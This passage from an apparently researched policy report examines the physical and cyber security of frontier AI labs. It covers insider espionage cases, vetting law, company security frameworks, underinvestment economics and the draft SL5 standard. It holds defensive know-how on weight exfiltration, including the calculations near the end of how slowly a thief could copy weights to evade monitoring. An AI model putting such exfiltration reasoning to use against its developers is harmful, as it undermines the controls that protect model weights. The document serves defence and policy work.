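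OpenAI had recovered no files from the recorder's memory card, and in October neither the company nor the FBI had evidence of a leak. But in a court filing on 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September. He had sorted the files by date and content, and some had AI-generated transcripts. He appeared to have uploaded at least some to Dropbox, a file-sharing service, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. OpenAI's sweep found the recorder within two days of its installation, but if the prosecutors are right, the recording had begun some weeks before the sweep.

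OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data. Even if that is true, the loss could still be serious, because executives used the room to discuss unpublished research and technical progress, the kind of knowledge that RAND's workshop participants feared could leak through an overheard conversation.

### Allegations about Saudi Arabia

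Prosecutors have described many links between Alfozan and Saudi Arabia but have not charged him with acting as anyone's agent. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported that they told the court he was often in contact with an unnamed member of the royal family. They also said that a member of the Saudi military had booked and paid for a flight for Alfozan's wife and son several days after his arrest, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). In August and September he was in touch with Saudi Arabia's communications ministry, including the minister. He repeatedly asked an OpenAI tool about the company's dealings with that ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report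 that draws on the Financial Times. The recordings include at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government.

Some of this may have innocent explanations. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and was well known among Saudis in Silicon Valley. He was a venture partner at a firm in Riyadh, and he had said on a podcast that he hoped to take his expertise home one day. His lawyers say that he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government, that he booked his own flight home in advance, and that he gave investigators access to his phone.

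Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* reports that the indictment of 27 October charges him with intercepting oral communications, not with trade-secret theft or economic espionage. The maximum sentence is five years. In mid-November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. By 24 November they said they had found trade-secret material on his computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices.

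Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, released him that day on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. None of the allegations has yet been proved in court.

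Prosecutors in the same district have charged people with acting as Saudi agents before. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged* announced charges against three men for acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia by passing on information about Twitter users. The absence of such a charge against Alfozan is therefore some evidence that prosecutors do not think they can prove one, although the investigation is still open.

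### What an employer may ask

Both men passed the hiring checks of rich and careful companies. US law limits how much further those checks could have gone.

| | Private employer, mainly in California | Government clearance investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal history | A commercial report, after a conditional job offer and with the candidate's consent | Police, court and FBI records, including some that no ordinary employer may see |
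| Nationality | No preference for citizens unless a law or government contract requires it | Citizens only, with rare and limited exceptions |
| Foreign ties | Questions about outside jobs and conflicts of interest, put to everyone alike | A sworn list of foreign relatives, contacts, property and travel, with a duty to report new ones |
| Interviews | References, or a hired investigator whom the candidate knows about | Federal investigators question the candidate, colleagues and neighbours |
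| Lie detector | Banned for screening | Required by some agencies |
| After hiring | Monitoring of the company's own systems and premises | Continuous automated checks of government and commercial records |
| Penalty for lying | Dismissal | Up to five years in prison |

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires employers to get a candidate's written permission for a background report and to show the candidate a damaging report before acting on it. California generally limits the criminal record in such a report to seven years. The state also bars credit checks for most jobs but allows them for people who will handle trade secrets, so an AI company there can look for debts that a foreign intelligence service might exploit.

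Nationality is more difficult. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and the Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most of them to prefer citizens over recent permanent residents. If OpenAI had turned Alfozan away in 2025 because he was not American, he could have filed a complaint. A company may prefer citizens to people on temporary visas, but that rule would exclude a large part of the field's talent.

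The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers from requiring, or even suggesting, a lie-detector test. One exception allows a test as part of a specific investigation into a loss such as theft or industrial espionage. The employer must reasonably suspect someone who had access to what went missing, and must explain the grounds in writing. OpenAI could probably have asked Alfozan to take a test after it found the recorder, but it could not have tested him when he applied for the job.

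All three laws make exceptions for national security, but an AI company can't use these exceptions unless the government acts first. Under the Civil Rights Act, an employer may reject someone who fails a security requirement that the government has imposed by statute or executive order. The immigration law permits a citizens-only rule where a law, regulation or government contract requires one. The polygraph law lets the federal government test the staff of contractors for the defence department and certain intelligence agencies, as well as some FBI contractors.

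The loss of the polygraph matters least. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council, part of the US science academies, considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. If the test were sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 loyal employees would also fail. If the threshold were set so that only about 40 loyal employees failed, eight of the ten spies would pass.

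### What a clearance adds

An American who needs a clearance fills in a questionnaire covering up to ten years of homes, jobs and foreign contacts. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators interview the applicant and people who know them, and check the answers against government files. Officials then weigh the results under 13 headings, including foreign influence, debt and outside activities. Cleared people must report foreign travel and close foreign contacts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most of these investigations, also continuously searches databases for signs of trouble such as arrests, unusual finances and foreign travel.

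Some of this applies directly to Ding. His badge record showed him in California while he was in China. Checking it against border data could have exposed the discrepancy, but Google had no right to see that data. He would also have had to report his post at Rongshu and his own company. He could have lied, as he did to Google by omission, but a lie would have been grounds for removing his access even if no one could prove theft.

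Alfozan's case poses the opposite problem, because many of his Saudi ties were public. Clearance officials could have treated those ties as a risk and refused him a clearance. A private employer that rejected him over them would have had to show that it was acting on a conflict of interest and not on his origins. It could safely have required all employees to disclose outside roles, such as a partnership in a foreign investment firm, and kept anyone with a current conflict out of related negotiations.

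As non-citizens, the two men could not ordinarily have held a security clearance. A cleared workplace would have excluded them under its citizenship rule, without any investigation, along with every honest colleague of the same status. The cases are therefore weak evidence that clearance investigations find spies.

The Google and OpenAI cases are better evidence for ordinary internal controls than for government security. Without a state's help, Google could have set up alerts for bulk uploads to personal accounts, and OpenAI could have locked its executive rooms properly and put a camera in them.

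### The nearest private substitute

The SL5 Task Force, which is drafting a technical standard for RAND's fifth security level, has tried to design the best vetting a company could do alone. Its scheme has five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, meant to match scrutiny to the harm a person could do, so that only the few people with the most dangerous access face the most intrusive checks. The Task Force calls this scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances and leaves open whether it is enough.

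The caution is justified because private vetting can miss a planted employee. A private investigator can confirm that a candidate's degree is real, that a past employer existed and that debts are manageable, but a foreign intelligence service would make sure its recruit passed these checks. The evidence most likely to expose the recruit is in government files, which a company could not access however much it spent at SenL-5. Companies also need candidates' consent for intrusive checks. They can make such checks a condition of a sensitive post, within the law, but a rival with lighter vetting may then hire the candidate.

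Commercial hiring checks can miss an applicant who uses a false identity. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains other firms' staff in security, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. He had passed video interviews and used the identity of a real American, whose background check was clean. KnowBe4 discovered the problem when his new laptop began loading malware.

Anthropic is also worried about insiders. In the papers for its share listing in November 2026, it told investors that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more such attempts. It also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure staff after they joined, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

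### Spy-catchers on the payroll

The companies have responded by hiring people who did this work for the government. Constantin, summarising a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own employees. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became OpenAI's head of corporate security in August 2025. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA.

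AI companies have also restricted access to their buildings. OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and what the Financial Times called tented spaces, and keeps visitor rooms separate from staff rooms. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

These measures have had some success. OpenAI had a team searching for listening devices, which many companies lack, and it found one. But Mahairas had been in his post for more than a year when Alfozan allegedly began recording, and an engineer still got into the executives' conference room. Former officers know how spies recruit people and hide their activities, but they lose their legal powers and access to classified files when they resign.

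Stricter internal security also has drawbacks for staff who mean no harm. In the week of Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The three published a letter arguing that abrupt dismissals could discourage colleagues from raising safety concerns, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested after hiding recording device in conference room*. The dispute did not involve espionage, but if an insider-risk team uses the same logs to find spies and to find staff who break information rules, some employees will wonder which it is looking for.

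### Foreign researchers and cleared spies

The strongest practical argument against requiring government clearances at AI companies is that some leading researchers would have to leave. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, found in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers working at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Many have since become US citizens, which allows them to hold a clearance, although close relatives abroad often slow the investigation. Even straightforward applicants commonly waited more than half a year for a Top Secret clearance in 2024, and an AI company may release several models in that time.

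Whether a company could require security clearances depends largely on how many people would need one. Nevo and colleagues at RAND considered cutting access to the weights to the low tens of people, and a company could find that many citizens or wait for their clearances. But the people who know the algorithmic insights are the ones who came up with them, and a clearance rule would exclude some of them. The government can give a non-citizen with rare expertise limited access to classified material, up to the level of Secret, but it does so sparingly, and this access would not cover the material that an SL5 company would want to protect. For insights, a private scheme that can admit foreign researchers therefore has an advantage over clearances, even if it checks them less thoroughly.

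People with security clearances have also spied. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years and passed two polygraph tests in that time. He had worked for the agency for more than two decades before he began, so even the most thorough check at hiring would have found nothing. Ding, too, had been at Google for nearly three years before his first upload. Such cases are a strong reason not to keep trusting people just because they were once cleared, and part of the reason the US government has replaced periodic reviews with continuous vetting. They are weaker evidence against screening for planted employees and applicants with invented pasts, who have something to hide when they apply. Nobody outside government can tell how many such people background investigations have stopped, because agencies rarely announce that they have turned away a suspected spy.

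## What the AI companies promise and what reviews found

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written and published their own framework for how much security a model should have at a given level of capability. Although the companies can change them, the frameworks show which attackers each company thinks it can stop. None of the three promises to stop the strongest states.

### Three frameworks

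Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic will keep at least its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. For the industry, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, the level designed to stop standard operations by states. This recommendation covers any model that could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

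Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It promises that once models can automate research, it will fund "moonshot" projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. It also promises to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, including from insiders.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into High and Critical. A model with High capabilities needs a matching security standard, which OpenAI describes with a list of controls such as layered defences, restricted access and independent audits. OpenAI does not tie the list to a RAND level or name the attackers the controls should stop, so an outsider can't easily tell what would count as failure. OpenAI had not yet written a security standard for Critical models, and it promised to halt further development of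 any such model until it had.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which the company revised twice in 2025, uses RAND's levels. It recommends about SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone carry out a mass-casualty biological attack or a severe cyberattack. It recommends SL3 for a model that has sharply accelerated AI research and SL4 for one that could fully automate a research team's work.

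| | Attackers it aims to stop | Attackers it leaves out | What it says about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies | Sophisticated insiders, and states using novel attacks | Recommends SL4 only for the industry as a whole, and wants outside bodies or national regulators to judge companies' safety arguments |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | No named grade | None by name | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
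| Google DeepMind (2025) | From opportunists (SL2) to standard state operations (SL4), depending on the model | The strongest states' top-priority operations | Treats its levels as advice to the whole industry, and may make its own adoption depend on what others do |

All three companies allow themselves to do less if their rivals do less. A reasonable argument for this is that if five companies have equally capable models, a state can steal from the least protected one, so extra security at the other four does little for the public. But if every company reasons this way, they could all keep their security below a level that each considers necessary.

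The argument also fails for a company that is ahead of its rivals, because a thief could not get an equally good model elsewhere. Anthropic accepts this. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model able to automate AI research, it has committed to delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. The commitment lapses once Anthropic itself judges that it no longer has a significant lead.

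### Anthropic's retreat from states

Anthropic has published more versions of its framework than its rivals have, so its changes of position are easier to follow. In the first version, from September 2023, it said that a company with ASL-3 models should harden its security against non-state attackers and have some defence against states. It also promised not to train or deploy more capable models without adequate safeguards.

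The October 2024 version kept that commitment but narrowed the list of attackers it covered. Anthropic left out state programmes that specifically target it and about ten non-state groups with similar resources, reasoning that further testing should confirm that the model would not make these attackers meaningfully more dangerous. This reasoning is plausible for biological weapons, since a state with its own weapons laboratories may not need a chatbot's help, but it does not cover a state that wants the model for its own AI industry or for cyberattacks.

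In October 2024, Anthropic listed the controls it planned for ASL-3, including a structured insider-threat programme, sweeps for listening devices, and decoy files that look like model weights and raise an alarm when opened.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It argued that the standard was meant to address the threat of large numbers of people getting help with weapons from an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get that help by tricking the model than by stealing it. It also said the few employees able to steal the weights made little difference to that risk.

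Later that month Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a new model, Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people had to approve access to the weights, and the company had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding them. These controls also hinder state attackers, though Anthropic does not claim they would stop them.

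The largest change came in February 2026 with version 3.0, when Anthropic stopped promising to reach an acceptable level of risk whatever its competitors did. It argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. In explaining the change, it also cited RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible.

RAND's judgement only partly supports the change, because it was about SL5, not SL4, the level Anthropic now recommends for the industry but declines to commit to unilaterally. The argument about competitors is more relevant to SL4, but by Anthropic's own account, the situation that argument describes had not yet arisen when the company rewrote the policy.

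The change also removed some pressure on the company. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped the AI-testing group METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, describes the policies' first goal as forcing companies to work urgently on safeguards. A commitment could do this without being unbreakable, as long as falling short of it would be embarrassing. By that reasoning, a company that has never claimed it can stop state attackers has little to be embarrassed about when it can't.

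Version 3.0 replaced some of the old commitments with public goals. Anthropic grades its own progress on these goals and has met some of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 it completed an automated system for finding ways around its models' safeguards, nearly three months early. Its goal for state-level security was easier to meet. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched its moonshot security projects and counted that goal as achieved, although launching these research projects does not yet protect any model weights.

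### At or just below SL3

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to Daily Sabah, Reuters could not verify the report and got no immediate comment from either company.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security practices, supported the ranking on the record. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes her as saying that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She said that to withstand a state such as China, they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and limit employees' access. She also thought they would need classified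 threat assessments and specialist help from the government.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The report drew extra attention because US officials had just disclosed that the two companies' software could break some widely used encryption.

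Without seeing the assessments, outsiders can't tell who carried them out, when, or how the assessors rated a company that met only some SL3 requirements. RAND's levels also list measures that experts expect to work against a given kind of attacker, so a company could complete the SL3 list and still lose its weights to criminals, or fall short of it and never suffer a theft.

The evidence is better for Anthropic, because the company has admitted that its defences would not stop some state attackers. In August it published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page account of the dangers its models pose and of its defences. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, Anthropic designed its protections against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and put sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days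 out of scope. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers.

The last claim is convenient for Anthropic, which has only partial knowledge of its rivals' security. But a company gains little by telling foreign intelligence services that it can't keep them out, so its admission about its own defences is credible. The report also lists ten controls on the weights, six of which have caveats that Anthropic blacked out. Outsiders know that most of the controls have limitations, but not which controls or how serious the limitations are.

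Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing sites from several providers, some with better security than others. It is also checking customers' identities and disguising some of the model's reasoning, to make the model's abilities harder to copy through ordinary use. As copying gets harder, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive, according to ai.rud.is.

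Responding to the Financial Times report, Anthropic said that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem required continued cooperation between companies and governments. Gupta reports no reply from OpenAI, so the public case against OpenAI is weaker, since it rests on the two unnamed sources and Rosen. The report did not rank Google DeepMind.

### Two incidents that spared the weights

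Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Cade Metz reported the incident in The New York Times more than a year later, in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (2024).

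OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the hack in April 2023. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but a state has good reason to disguise its hackers as private individuals, and the FBI and intelligence agencies could have checked the hacker's identity against evidence that OpenAI did not have.

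The theft involved algorithmic insights, which none of the frameworks protects as explicitly as weights. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, later wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for leaking information. He said the dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him because of his security concerns and disputed his account of the company's security.

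In April 2026 Anthropic received an outside tip that contractors had been using models without permission. The contractors worked for companies that label data for Anthropic, and had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They could use several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors had access for several weeks. Mythos Preview was available to them for about two of those weeks, without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons.

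Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. According to the company's risk report, nobody took weights or customer data. Unauthorised use is much less serious than theft of the weights, because a company can revoke access but cannot recover a copied file. But someone with a few weeks' free use of a model can still ask it dangerous questions or collect its answers for distillation.

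Neither incident appears to have required a state's resources. They involved a staff forum and a supplier's platform, which companies tend to guard less carefully than the weights. Anthropic responded quickly but depended on someone else to notice the problem, as Google had with Linwei Ding. Protecting against either would have cost much less than building an SL5 facility.

### Why a company may stop short

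A company may rationally decide that the next security improvement would cost more than it saves. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland set out the standard model of this decision in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002).

Let *v* be the chance of a breach if the company spends nothing more, *L* the loss from a breach, and *z* the extra spending. Let *S(z, v)* be the chance of a breach after that spending. The company's net benefit is then:

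[*v* − *S(z, v)*] × *L* − *z*

Each extra dollar spent on security adds less protection than the one before, so the company should stop when one more dollar reduces its expected loss by only one dollar. For two broad families of *S*, Gordon and Loeb showed that the best spending is never more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss *vL*. Later researchers found other plausible forms of *S* for which the best spending exceeds this limit, so it is only a rule of thumb.

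In one of the two families, which is especially relevant to attacks by states, *S* equals *v* raised to the power (α*z* + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. Spending enough to make α*z* equal to 1 squares the chance of a breach. That cuts a 50 per cent chance to 25 per cent, but a 99 per cent chance only to about 98 per cent. A company that expects a determined state to get in anyway will therefore spend its money on defending against attackers it can stop.

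No one has measured which curve fits an AI company, but RAND's experts gave several attack routes the top score for the most capable states. Much of the protection at the higher levels comes from independent layers working together, so half an SL4 programme may provide much less than half of the protection.

The model includes only the company's own losses. In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended it to losses borne by others, in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*. The best level of spending for society depends on everyone's losses, but the company considers only its own, so its shortfall grows with the share of losses that others bear.

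Some invented numbers show how wide the gap could be. Suppose a security programme costs $3 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance that someone steals a company's best model from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. A theft costs the company $5 billion. It costs everyone else $100 billion, for example through cyberattacks or the loss of a military advantage.

| Billions of dollars a year | Company | Others | Society as a whole |
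|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the programme (10%) | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Expected loss with it (2%) | 0.1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Gain from the programme | 0.4 | 8 | 8.4 |
| Gain after paying $3 billion | −2.6 | 8 | 5.4 |

A company that paid for the programme would be $2.6 billion worse off each year, although society would gain $5.4 billion. By Gordon and Loeb's rule of thumb, the company should spend no more than about $0.18 billion a year (37 per cent of $0.5 billion), and society no more than about $3.9 billion.

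The $100 billion is the least certain figure. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Metz in 2024 that the theft of the company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. Models have become much more capable since, and Anthropic's recommendation of SL4 implies that it expects more harm from the theft of future ones. The programme would still be worth its cost to society if outside losses were only $32.5 billion, because the total would then be $37.5 billion, and 8 per cent of that is $3 billion.

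### Six weeks of research

Security work can also delay a company's models. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) of its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve both the protection of weights and the model's alignment with human values. Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

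Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. It is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Outsiders can't tell how exposed the company had been without knowing how serious those issues were, but with so many, a patient attacker would probably have had many possible ways in to try.

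Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own, partly written by its AI model Claude, which leaves attackers fewer suppliers to exploit. RAND objected to companies building their own security tools. AI that finds flaws cheaply may have weakened that objection, but Claude could repeat the same mistake in many programs.

Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, the delay uses up nearly half the lead. American and Chinese models are usually six to 12 months apart, so the same delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that gap.

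Suppose that in the earlier example the lost time costs the company another $2 billion a year in sales, raising its shortfall to $4.6 billion. If customers buy a similar model from a rival, society loses much less than $2 billion, because the rival gains those sales. A company therefore has more reason to fear delay than the public does.

The delay is harder to justify by its effect on the national lead. If the lead over China is nine months, or 39 weeks, and a theft would wipe it out, a six-week delay saves more time than it takes only if it cuts the chance of theft by more than 15 percentage points. The programme in the example cuts it by eight, so on this measure alone the delay would not be worthwhile. The calculation leaves out the damage a thief could do with the model, and a delay spent on building secure clusters should protect later models too. Still, someone who cares mainly about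 winning a race could reasonably object to slow security measures.

### The company's own stake

One objection to the underinvestment argument is that model weights are an AI company's main asset, which companies usually protect. If a theft cost the company $37.5 billion instead of $5 billion, the programme would pay for itself. That loss would be 7.5 per cent of the value of a $500 billion company, which is not an absurd estimate. A company that sells to banks and governments also has a reputation to protect, and Anthropic's recent delay shows that a company will sometimes accept a large cost before anything has gone wrong.

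However, a company whose weights are stolen still has its model and its customers, and will probably have a better model within months. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights would be more likely to use them in secret than to offer them to the company's American customers. The company may not discover the theft, and if it does, the public may not hear about it. OpenAI kept a 2023 intrusion private for more than a year.

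Losing algorithmic insights could hurt the company more, because a rival can apply them to every later model. Companies therefore have a strong reason to guard their methods against competitors, but less reason to worry about a state that would use them for military purposes, since most of that harm would fall on others. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so its owners have no extra financial reason to prevent a theft that would endanger a country as well as ruin the company.

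The companies' reported position at about SL3 fits this account, since criminals and commercial rivals are the thieves most likely to cost them money. A simpler explanation is that SL4 is very difficult. Confidential computing, one of its main technologies, was not ready for production in 2024. Both explanations are probably true. Anthropic's November announcement gives some support to the first, because restricted clusters and a large transfer of staff required no government help, and the company could have started both earlier if it had been willing to give up the time.

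### Money, rules and state help

A subsidy of $2.6 billion a year would make the programme in the example worthwhile for the company. But it is not the best remedy for companies that can raise such sums from investors, because part of it would pay for security they would have bought anyway. The money also would not restore time lost to a rival, unless the rival had to slow down too.

Rules better protect companies from losing ground to domestic competitors when they improve security, because every frontier company would have to reach the same level before it trains or deploys a given kind of model. Anthropic argues that outside governance of all frontier developers is probably the best way to apply its recommendations, and Amodei wants the law to require companies to assess their security before training. A large company that can afford to comply may welcome rules that its smaller competitors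 can't meet. Foreign developers would also remain outside American rules, so complying would still reduce the American lead over them.

Rules are probably more useful than money for moving companies from SL3 to SL4. A company can build or buy most of the measures, though it may need advice on what state attackers do. A rule requiring SL5 today, however, would force companies to choose between breaking the law and closing their most advanced projects. SL5 depends partly on powers that only a government has, such as clearance investigations.

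State help could also encourage companies to spend more of their own money on security. In the version of Gordon and Loeb's model where spending squares the chance of a breach, a company with a 99 per cent chance of a $5 billion breach reduces its expected loss by only about $50 million. If government warnings and vetting first lowered that chance to 50 per cent, the same spending would reduce the expected loss by $1.25 billion.

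## The draft standard for stopping the strongest states

In 2024 RAND listed what an SL5 company would need, but it did not give engineers a specification. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security specialists, has started to write one. It published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). A company could meet much of the draft with money and discipline. Other parts are substitutes for powers that only a government has, and a few depend on unfinished research.

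### The Task Force and its attacker

Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner founded the Task Force in March 2025 at the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that Reiner runs. By the time the draft appeared, its technical group had grown to about 100 people, including engineers from frontier AI companies, government security specialists and data-centre operators. Thiergart and colleagues thank contributors including Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer; and Rob Joyce, formerly of the National Security Agency (NSA). The contributors do not necessarily endorse the draft, and their help does not commit any company to following it.

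The Task Force wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to. It isn't asking them to adopt it now, but the draft concentrates on buildings, chips and trained staff because these take years to prepare.

The draft standard is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. The SL5 Task Force's web edition of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) takes 262 from the same catalogue and estimates that a company could put them in place within six to 12 months. The SL5 list is shorter only because the draft leaves out most ordinary measures, which later versions will take from the Pentagon's rules for secret data in the cloud. The Task Force updated the text on 4 June 2026 but still calls it version 0.1, according to the web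 edition's *About* page (2026).

The draft standard assumes an attacker in RAND's OC5 category, with about 1,000 people, up to $1 billion and years to work. It also assumes that the target company is close to fully automating AI research. Such a company would earn more by having its best model do research than by selling access to it, so it could afford to keep the model off the internet.

Sabotage is also a danger. Thiergart (2025) argued in a talk, *Security*, that rivals would have more reason to sabotage each other as they drew level, because a company that lost a few weeks at the wrong moment might never catch up. The draft therefore protects the weights against tampering and destruction as well as copying. It also covers research code, the data that goes into a model and the answers that come out.

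The timetable may be too slow. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a company that was not ready for SL5 until 2029 would have gone without it during the most dangerous year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also says that, on the present path, automated research will probably arrive before SL5.

### A network inside a network

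The design has two layers of isolation. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, is not connected to the internet or any other outside network. Researchers develop and use models on it. It also contains weight enclaves, which are smaller networks for the most sensitive models and for the machines that must read their weights. Those machines train the models, run them, or let researchers study their inner workings. Each enclave is in a single building and has no direct network link to any other enclave.

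Someone has to test and cryptographically sign each program before it enters an enclave, and the machines there won't run unsigned code. Researchers can't run commands interactively there. On the outer network, AI models may write and run their own experiments without a full human review of each program, as long as the experiments stay on confined machines with few privileges. Automated research would be very slow if a person had to approve every step.

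The SL5 Network can join several sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco. The cables between sites run outside the company's walls, so the network's isolation there depends on encryption. At each end, the traffic passes through two encryptors in series, made by different manufacturers. If a state knows of a flaw in one, the other still hides the data. The NSA applies the same "Rule of Two" when agencies protect classified data with commercial products. If each product had a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw the attacker could use, and the flaws were independent, the attacker would have a 1 per cent chance of getting through both. Real products may share a component or a software library, which would make that chance higher.

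### The cap on outbound data

The most distinctive measure relies on the size of the weights. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave, and software cannot raise the limit. The time needed to copy a model out is

time in seconds = 8 × parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ bits per second

A model with one trillion parameters (learned numbers), stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. The same limit also restricts how much useful work can leave the enclave. The last column of this table assumes four bytes of text per token.

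| Limit on outbound data | Time to copy the weights | Text that can leave each second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 310 million tokens |
| 32 megabits a second | 2.9 days | 1 million tokens |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 31,000 tokens |
| 85 kilobits a second | 3 years | 2,700 tokens |

The draft leaves each company to choose a limit that suits its model and its attackers. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions*, from the June edition, still lists the right limit as unsettled.

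At one megabit a second, a thief would need the whole connection for 93 days, and the researchers waiting for results would notice. A thief who used only 1 per cent of the capacity to avoid attention would need about 25 years. The cap therefore works well with even simple monitoring of how much data leaves.

Thiergart and colleagues intend the limit on outgoing data to work even when monitoring fails, which is much harder. An attacker with years available can wait 93 days, and could halve the wait by rounding each of the model's weights to four bits, which would reduce its quality somewhat. To make an undetected theft take three years, the company would have to set the limit at about 85 kilobits a second, little faster than an old dial-up modem. That would be very restrictive for a company running thousands of AI agents. The draft suggests ways to send less, such as removing the model's written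 reasoning and sending only its conclusions.

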